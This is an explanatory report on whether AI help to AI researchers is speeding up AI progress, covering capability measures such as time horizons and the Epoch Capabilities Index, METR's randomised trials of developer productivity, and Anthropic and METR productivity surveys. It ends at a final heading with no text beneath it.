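# Is AI Assistance to AI Researchers Already Speeding Up AI Progress?

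## What would it mean for AI help to bend a capability trend?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Part of it is science, which includes forming hypotheses, designing experiments and deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Much of the rest is engineering, such as writing code, fixing bugs, building datasets and monitoring experiments for crashes. Companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now give a growing share of this work to their own AI systems, and their researchers often use new models before the public can.

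Observers disagree about how much this matters. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe two views in *When AI Builds AI*. One is that the companies have entered the early stages of a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. The computer scientist I. J. Good predicted this kind of "intelligence explosion" in 1964. The other view is that a coding assistant is just one more software tool, like the spreadsheet that replaced paper. Both views allow that AI saves researchers some time, but they disagree about whether the saved time makes AI itself improve faster. The natural place to look for an answer is the capability trend, which tracks what the best models can do over time. AI help bends the trend if it makes it climb faster than it otherwise would.

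### Two measures of capability

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed one measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on mostly software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success changes as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

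A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, and a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The human times used to measure difficulty are for someone new to the project, who lacks the background of a long-serving employee. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, but the rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

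Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A shorter doubling time means faster growth. If the doubling time were six months, a one-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours in two years. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, and on ordinary axes it appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, so a straight line means the doubling time is constant.

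It also means steady progress only if every doubling is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, but rose regularly elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR also has too few long tasks, and warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Even below 16 hours, the usual error is about a factor of two in each direction, according to a January note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026).

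The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Single benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) go out of date, because good models soon score near 100% and the test no longer separates them. ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale, much as examiners can compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

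expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score climbs as capability increases. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is designed to be linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Steady progress therefore adds the same number of points every year and forms a straight line on ordinary axes. The index roughly matches the time horizon measure. When the index was new, Epoch AI noted that a five-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

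ECI points may not represent equal steps in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of cleverness as the step from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a related weakness. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. For these reasons, a straight line doesn't prove steady progress. A change of slope is more informative, particularly if it appears in both measures, although both could still share a distortion if developers train their models towards the kinds of tasks in benchmarks.

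### From faster code to a steeper trend

AI help could bend the capability trend through a chain of four effects: faster coding, more productive researchers, faster research across the company, and faster model improvement. Each effect has its own multiplier, so a claim that AI makes a company "four times faster" is hard to interpret without knowing which multiplier it refers to.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a person produces per hour. It usually comes from a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. Some of the extra code may add little value, because AI may use more lines for the same function or write things that hardly anyone needed. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR's own office, including redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. His colleagues use the term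 "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including work other than code. It is normally smaller than coding uplift, as a worked example by METR (2026) shows. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for pull requests only. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer instead fills the day with extra pull requests, they finish four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The true gain in value lies between 33% and 50%, well below the doubling in coding speed, since the engineer chose the extra pull requests partly because they had become quicker.

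If AI writes pull requests ten times as fast, the old day's work takes 4.4 hours, so the engineer finishes it 1.8 times as quickly. Even if the code were instant, the work would take four hours, because the documents still take that long. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. If the engineer fills the rest of the day with more code and values the two kinds of work as METR's example assumes, output rises about 3.2 times.

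Kwa distinguishes two kinds of researcher uplift. A serial uplift of three is as useful as having every researcher work three times as fast. A parallel uplift of three is as useful as having three times as many researchers, which usually helps less because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

The overall research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of a company's AI progress, taking into account that progress also needs computing power. Researchers supply ideas and the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If researchers produce three times as many ideas on the same chips, most of the extra ideas wait to be tested. Using a weighting that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed, Kwa calculates that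 researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5 before the overall pace doubled. On that weighting, the engineer's uplift of 3.2 gives an overall speedup of a little under 1.9.

The last link is from research to the trend, and research is again only one of the inputs, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey of forecasters from August 2025, combines the two sources of improvement in one quantity, effective compute. For example, a model trained with twice the computation, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. AI help with research speeds up improvements in algorithms but doesn't change the size of the training run. If algorithms and training computation each supply half of the growth in effective compute, and capability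 follows effective compute, then research that moves 1.9 times as fast makes the trend about 1.4 times as steep and shortens a doubling time of six months to a little over four.

So a tenfold gain in code makes the trend 1.4 times as steep. The assumptions are only illustrative, and others would give quite different figures, but the arithmetic shows that the volume of code isn't a direct measure of progress. AI can also help at later steps in the chain without writing any code. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. With help of that kind, coding figures would understate AI's effect on progress.

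### A step, a steeper slope and a rising slope

A trend can depart from its old line in several ways. The table gives invented ECI scores for the best available model at six-month intervals and converts them into doubling times, counting five points as one doubling of the time horizon.

| Path | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months | Doubling time of the time horizon |
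|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 170 | 175 | 6 months throughout |
| Step | 150 | 155 | 165 | 170 | 175 | 180 | 6 months again after the jump |
| Steeper slope | 150 | 155 | 165 | 175 | 185 | 195 | 3 months from the bend onward |
| Rising slope | 150 | 155 | 161 | 168 | 176 | 185 | falls from 6 months to 3.3 |

In a step, one unusually good model arrives and progress then continues at its former rate. A company might cause a step by training a much larger model than usual. A steeper slope is a lasting increase in pace, but growth is still exponential, with a shorter but constant doubling time. Only the rising slope is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

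The step and the steeper slope are identical for the first twelve months, so nobody could tell them apart until another model came out. At twelve months, the rising slope is only one ECI point above the unchanged line, which would be hard to notice. Real data can also mix the shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves, including one made of two separate straight lines, for models with and without step-by-step reasoning, which allowed both a jump and a new slope.

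AI help could produce either kind of lasting bend. If it makes research 1.5 times as fast and never does more than that, the trend steepens once and then continues at the new slope. For the slope to keep rising, each generation of models has to speed up research by more than the last one did. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, expected the effect to start showing once AI made companies' internal research about twice as fast. It suggested that models with six-month time horizons could do this, perhaps in early 2028.

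### Faster than it would have been

Companies kept the old trend going by hiring more researchers and buying far more chips. Kwa puts the growth in computing power at threefold a year. METR's 2025 survey described the investment behind the existing pace as already potentially unsustainable. The effect of AI help should therefore be measured against the progress the same companies would have made without it, which no one can observe directly.

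The slope of a capability trend can understate or overstate AI's contribution. Suppose ECI keeps rising by five points every half-year, but would have slowed to four without AI because the easy ideas were running out. The line on the chart would be straight, even though a fifth of the progress was due to AI. Or suppose the rise goes from five points to eight, when additional chips alone would have brought it to seven. The chart would show a large acceleration, but only one of the three extra points would be AI-attributable acceleration, the part of the rise that AI assistance caused. The causes can also be hard to separate. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them, which makes it harder to decide whether to credit the results to the AI or to the chips.

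AI help could bend a capability trend without AI doing all of the research. Toner and colleagues use the term full automation to mean that AI systems drive the entire research process. Chan and colleagues treat automation as a matter of degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. Even very extensive automation of coding is not full automation of research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That company could still depend on people to choose what to study. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

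In April 2026, in the document published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set itself a more exact test by asking whether there had been a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress". A one-time jump would not pass because it is not sustained, and a speedup from extra chips would not be attributable to AI. A doubling in the amount of code written would not pass either, because code is only part of the overall pace. In November the outside group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually deep access to the company. Two weeks later, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic and METR are both trying to work out how much faster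 the models now improve than they would without AI help, and whether that margin grows with each new model.

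## Do controlled trials show developers working faster with AI?

AI help could make AI capabilities improve faster by first helping people finish programming tasks faster, and this first step is the one researchers can test most directly. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly choose which tasks or which people get AI help. The tasks done with AI are then no easier on average than the rest, so a difference in working time that is too large to be luck must come from the AI. Without random assignment the comparison is biased, because developers use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help.

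The best-known trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. Later results mostly point to a speedup, but its size has become harder to measure because more and more programmers refuse to work without AI.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 changes to them. The projects were ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code.

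Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting larger jobs where possible so that most would take two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands, and most used the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When AI wasn't allowed, they could still use a search engine, but not generative AI. METR paid $150 an hour, which gave developers no reason to hurry, whether or not they could use AI.

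Several earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. METR instead timed tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI. The recorded time included corrections made after a colleague reviewed the code, so developers could not appear faster by submitting careless work.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

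log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε.

T is the time a task took, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was not. F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. AI increased the time by an estimated 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that estimate, developers worked at about 84% of their normal pace. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, partly because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. Developers forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the others, and the equation corrects for that difference.

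Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their measured time was 19% longer with AI, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they were not bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the times the tasks actually took. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since the slowdown shrank as the predicted saving grew and disappeared on tasks where they predicted a saving of a third or more.

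### Where the time went

The slowdown is odd because the developers were free to ignore AI when it wasn't helping. It makes sense only if they overestimated how much it was helping. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism as one of five likely causes, along with the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and background knowledge that nobody had written down.

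METR's staff labelled the developers' screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes unaided and took 119 with AI, the checking, cleaning up and waiting would total roughly 15 minutes, not counting time spent writing prompts. Developers were also idle somewhat more often with AI. One participant said that in his ordinary work he would turn to social media while a prompt ran and stay there long after it had finished, though he did so less during the trial.

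The checking was necessary, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions in Cursor and over half said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and solved it by hand. Another, who had maintained a browser-like project of about a million lines since 2012, found that agents' code didn't follow conventions used in dozens of neighbouring files. One model kept adding a made-up constant to his code, with explanations that a web standard required it. A speed improvement to the code took him more than four hours instead of the half hour he expected, although he also misjudged how long some tasks would take without AI.

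Strict quality standards add to this burden, since a reviewer on such a project will reject code that merely works. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections after review with AI and 9 without. That difference could be chance, and Becker and colleagues saw no general drop in the quality of submitted code. The developers seem to have done most of the work needed to meet the standards before review, by fixing the AI's code themselves.

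Familiarity probably matters more. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as similar to work they had done before. One developer, who looked after a specialised part of his project, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Long-serving developers also know things that aren't written in any file, such as why a strange-looking line is still needed for old data, and an agent without that knowledge works like a new contributor.

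A common objection is that the participants didn't know how to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found few signs that practice helped. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference to the result. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But after publication a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours, and the estimated speedup for the two together was roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether developers with much more practice would have been faster with AI.

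The slowdown result is fairly robust. Times from the screen recordings give almost the same slowdown as the times developers reported for the same tasks. The estimate stays between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions about the tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end. The explanations for the slowdown are less certain because each rests on a small part of the data, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

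The developers may have felt faster because AI made the work easier. Some said that working with it took less effort, and the browser developer found that writing repetitive tests became a sort of game. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor. Developers may also have felt faster because they saw more code appear on the screen. For each hour that a task was expected to take without AI, they wrote 47% more code when they could use it, even though the work took longer. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the extra code.

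Other experiments had found large gains. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and others, cited by Becker and colleagues, participants finished a programming exercise 56% faster with AI. They had to write a very simple web server, a small, self-contained task of a kind common in models' training data. METR's trial used tasks at the other extreme, so the two results can both be true. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of the wider literature, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different indicators of productivity, of which a typical study used only five. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one simple answer for every setting.

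### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were increasingly using tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which let an agent carry out whole tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them. The data cover 143 projects, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

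| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers had apparently gone from a slowdown to a speedup in less than a year. But the later intervals for both the returning developers and the new recruits include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI helped. The new recruits had a smaller estimated speedup, even though some of them worked on smaller and younger projects, where the explanations for the first result would predict a bigger gain. With intervals this wide, that difference could easily be chance.

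The more serious problem is that the data leave out some developers and tasks. Some developers would no longer take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of those who did take part were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand.

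An invented example shows how this affects the estimate. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI makes no difference on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each.

| Tasks entered in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14 | −30% |
| Eight, with two of the quick ones held back | 16 | 13 | −19% |
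| Six, with all four quick ones held back | 12 | 12 | 0% |

In every row, AI actually cuts the time this developer's work takes by 30%. The coin flip still makes a fair comparison among the tasks it assigns, but the developer has left out the ones on which AI helps most. The same problem arises when the developers keenest to use AI don't take part in the trial.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and fewer people will put up with working more slowly at the lower rate. METR thinks the main cause was a growing belief in AI's usefulness, but the pay cut probably made the problem worse. It also makes the two trials harder to compare.

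Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish are easier than average, which makes working without AI look faster than it is. In the first trial, few tasks were left unfinished, and they were evenly split between those done with AI and those done without it.

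Developers who start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs also have to decide how much time to record for each. If they count the overlapping time toward both, the AI-assisted task looks slower than it was. If they leave out the waiting, they may also leave out time they spent checking on the agent. METR judged this a smaller problem than the missing tasks, but it makes the recorded times unreliable for anyone who runs several agents at once, which is one of the more promising ways to gain speed.

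The missing tasks could make the measured speedup too low, because developers can roughly tell which tasks AI will help with. The first trial showed this, and METR's released data from the second trial show a similar pattern. In the second trial, AI cut task time by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated cut of 25%. These figures are exploratory, and the contrast between tasks is weaker with a cut-off below an hour. If half of all developers and tasks were missing, and the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall speedup would be about 20%.

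That calculation is a guess, because nobody collected data on the withheld tasks. But it suggests that AI would have to speed up those tasks far more than any in the sample to turn METR's modest estimates into a doubling of speed. Cutting a task from twenty hours to two would be a large enough speedup, but nobody knows how many of the withheld tasks were like that.

Some of this selection was probably present in the first trial too. One participant said he had held back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI, along with open-ended new projects that were hard to write up as well-defined tasks. So the 19% slowdown may be somewhat too pessimistic for these developers' whole workload, even if it is right for the tasks they entered.

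METR thinks it likely that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. In its February progress report, METR (2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that the new data suggest "material acceleration". An increase is plausible, since most of the known biases hide a speedup. But METR's belief rests partly on what participants told it in conversation, and the first trial is the best evidence that developers can be wrong about how much they gain from AI. METR describes the data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

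### Trials on research work

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design from the end of November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data, run as fast as possible. They used either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its more recent Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved after eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

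Because everyone had the same task, nobody could keep the tasks they cared about out of the pilot. But the pilot has no group without AI, so the speedup over unaided work depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped. If Opus 4.6 already made this work 1.5 times as fast as unaided work, Fable 5 would make it 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the total would be 1.8. A script's running time is also an unusually clear target, since an agent can measure it after every change and try again, whereas much research consists of working out what to measure. The eight hours covered only active human work, so the result describes how much of people's time was saved. A project's calendar time may shrink by less if it spends days waiting for chips.

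*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared how long people took to reproduce published results with and without AI. Five people made 50 attempts to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They were randomly assigned to do half the attempts by hand and half with a coding agent running GPT-5.4, with a limit of three hours per attempt. The attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long. The real gap is probably wider, because five of the 25 attempts by hand reached the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did everything after a person started it.

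That figure warrants caution because all five participants co-wrote the paper and nobody checked whether the reproduced numbers were correct. The work also suited an agent very well. Reproducing a paper means installing software and getting a stranger's code to run, so a person doing it doesn't have the advantage of years of familiarity with the code. Conditions in METR's first trial were nearly the opposite, so the results might have differed even with the same AI model.

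*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes another experiment on much the same job, in which 288 researchers in 103 teams checked whether quantitative findings in social science could be reproduced. Teams that used ChatGPT as a collaborator did no better than teams without it, and teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did worse. The tool may explain part of the difference from Nadgir and colleagues' result, because the agent in their experiment ran the code and fixed errors by itself. The measures also differed, since Nadgir and colleagues recorded how long people took and the team experiment recorded how well they did the job.

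Finishing a task faster with AI may also make later work on the same code harder. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. A random half used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only general snippets, which they had to adapt. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, and it did worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code it had started from.

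Students making a noughts-and-crosses variant are very different from AI researchers, who will rarely have to give up their agents halfway through a project. But a researcher has to know whether an experiment tested what it was supposed to test. If a trial measures only the time until the program runs, its result includes the time saved but not the effect of any misunderstanding discovered a month later.

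### From open-source projects to AI companies

None of these trials measured staff at a leading AI company working on the company's own research. The 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects their speed in late 2026. The models in that trial could often write the core of a change but left out tests and documentation, whereas a METR note from May 2026 describes agents finishing some software projects that take days or weeks. Research code also tends to be newer and more disposable than a ten-year-old public library, which should favour AI. But company researchers know their own systems well and rely on much context that isn't written down. Both were among the likely reasons for the slowdown, and better models may have weakened them without removing them.

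Random assignment also can't correct for engineers doing more pull requests because AI has made them quick, and the problem grows as AI gets faster. In a more extreme version of that example, METR supposes that a document takes one hour, a pull request takes five, and AI cuts the pull request to one. For someone who divides their time equally between the two and needs both, the speed gain is 67% on the old mix of tasks and 200% on the new mix, while the value of their work rises by 124%. A trial's result therefore depends heavily on whether people chose its tasks with AI in mind. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a later survey.

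Clean comparisons are also getting harder to make. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes using records of how long tasks took people before they had AI, such as those behind METR's time horizons, because new records are so hard to collect. METR has considered shorter and better-paid experiments, and others that assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would make it even harder to recruit anyone who depends on AI. A company could run such a trial on its own staff, but it would have to deliberately slow some of them down. Outsiders might not learn the result. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

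AI company staff probably now finish many well-defined coding and engineering tasks substantially faster than they would without AI, and a speedup of about two times seems realistic for work that suits an agent. The trials don't support applying that figure to a researcher's whole job. Most estimates for the whole job come from researchers' own reports. If they overestimate their speed by as much as the 16 developers did in 2025, someone who reports working three times as fast is working twice as fast. Nobody has shown that this correction applies to different people using much better tools.

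## How much faster do AI researchers say they are?

Anthropic's staff estimated in September 2025 that AI made them about 1.25 times as productive, and in April 2026 that it made them about four times as productive. But the company asked different people each time, and it isn't clear that they were all estimating the same thing.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were the most capable models available, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. The answer choices in the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, were ranges, such as getting 0–20% "more done in the same time", so staff were estimating the volume of their output.

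The company's other surveys appear in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, seven researchers each spent more than two hours trying an early version of the model on their own research tasks. Six estimated productivity gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, and the seventh gave no figure. The median estimate is 25%, which is probably the origin of the often-quoted 1.25.

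Two months later, for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 people, most of them among the 30 staff who used its coding agent, Claude Code, the most. Their median estimate was a gain of 100%, or twice the output, and their mean was 220%, or 3.2 times. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic deliberately included people who weren't heavy users. The 16 answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. In groups this small, a few high answers can raise the mean a lot. Without the 700% answer, the mean would have been about 115%.

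The highest figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance" and reported a geometric mean of about four. (A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so very large answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean. For answers of two and eight, it is four, while the ordinary mean is five.) Kwa calls this figure a median, but the system card does not. According to METR, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack.

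| Date | Model | Who gave figures | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 researchers | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.35 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | 2 | 3.2 | – |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff, a wider mix | 2 | 2.5 | – |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | about 130 staff | – | – | about 4 |

The rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months therefore compares a median with a geometric mean. This matters little, because the geometric mean of the six answers from September is about 1.35. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. Between November and February, the mean fell from 3.2 to 2.5 although the model had improved, and Anthropic noted that its earlier surveys had focused on "superusers". The change in respondents may have hidden an improvement, so a similar change could have exaggerated the rise from 1.25 to 4.

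In the early weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

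### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It published the results in May. Unlike Anthropic, it asked separately about speed and about value, meaning what the respondent, their team or their managers would find valuable.

The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. It first asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need to hire as replacements, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. Someone who answered "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but the answers to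 these two questions differed noticeably. People evidently find it hard to put a number on value, even when they are trying to be consistent.

The sample has weaknesses. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. People who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200.

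METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted that current agents could do what two others described. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in the amount of output than in its value. It didn't have enough information to judge the other two.

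METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had felt faster while working more slowly. They may have overcorrected for that result, or AI may help less with their work. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for one month, which suggests that they find it useful. But METR used Claude to estimate the salaries, and what workers would pay is a poor measure of a benefit that goes mostly to their employer.

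### Being ten times faster without producing much more

Researchers can honestly report how much faster they work with AI and still give a misleading picture of how much more they achieve. Suppose a researcher wants an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would take 20 hours, which she would never have spent. With an agent it takes two, so she builds it. She is ten times as fast on this task, but if the dashboard is only as useful as three hours of her ordinary work, AI has gained her the equivalent of one hour, not 18.

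If she makes five such dashboards in a 40-hour week, she spends ten hours on them and 30 on her ordinary work, which AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same work would have taken 130 hours, so she can truthfully say that AI made her 3.25 times as fast. But the week's work is worth only as much as 45 hours of her ordinary work, 12.5% more than she would have produced without AI.

New tasks aren't always so marginal. Perhaps one dashboard would be worth 15 hours of her ordinary work, a second worth eight and a third worth three. She wouldn't make any of them if each took 20 hours, but if AI cuts that to two, she makes all three and gains 20 hours of value (26 hours' worth for six hours of work). A comparison based on her old tasks would miss this gain, while one based on her new tasks would show AI saving 54 hours. In a mathematical note, METR equates the true gain with the area under a demand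 curve, which plots how many tasks of a given kind someone would do depending on how long each one takes.

Some developers in METR's second trial said agents had changed which tasks they attempted (METR, 2026). METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents, too, have been comparing how long their current tasks take with and without AI. In METR's own survey, though, the gap between speed and value was smaller than METR had expected.

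This ambiguity makes the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview hard to use. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that Anthropic published almost nothing about the question or how seriously people had answered it. Read literally, the answer could mean a serial uplift of four for everything employees do, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls that very unlikely and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. It also suggests that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to four.

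A more modest reading is that last week's work would have taken the staff four times as long without AI. Like the researcher with her dashboards, they could be right about that and still be producing much less than four times the value. Anthropic says the fourfold figure matches its experience of the model, but adds that gains on individual tasks don't lead to equal gains in research progress.

### METR's objections to the February survey

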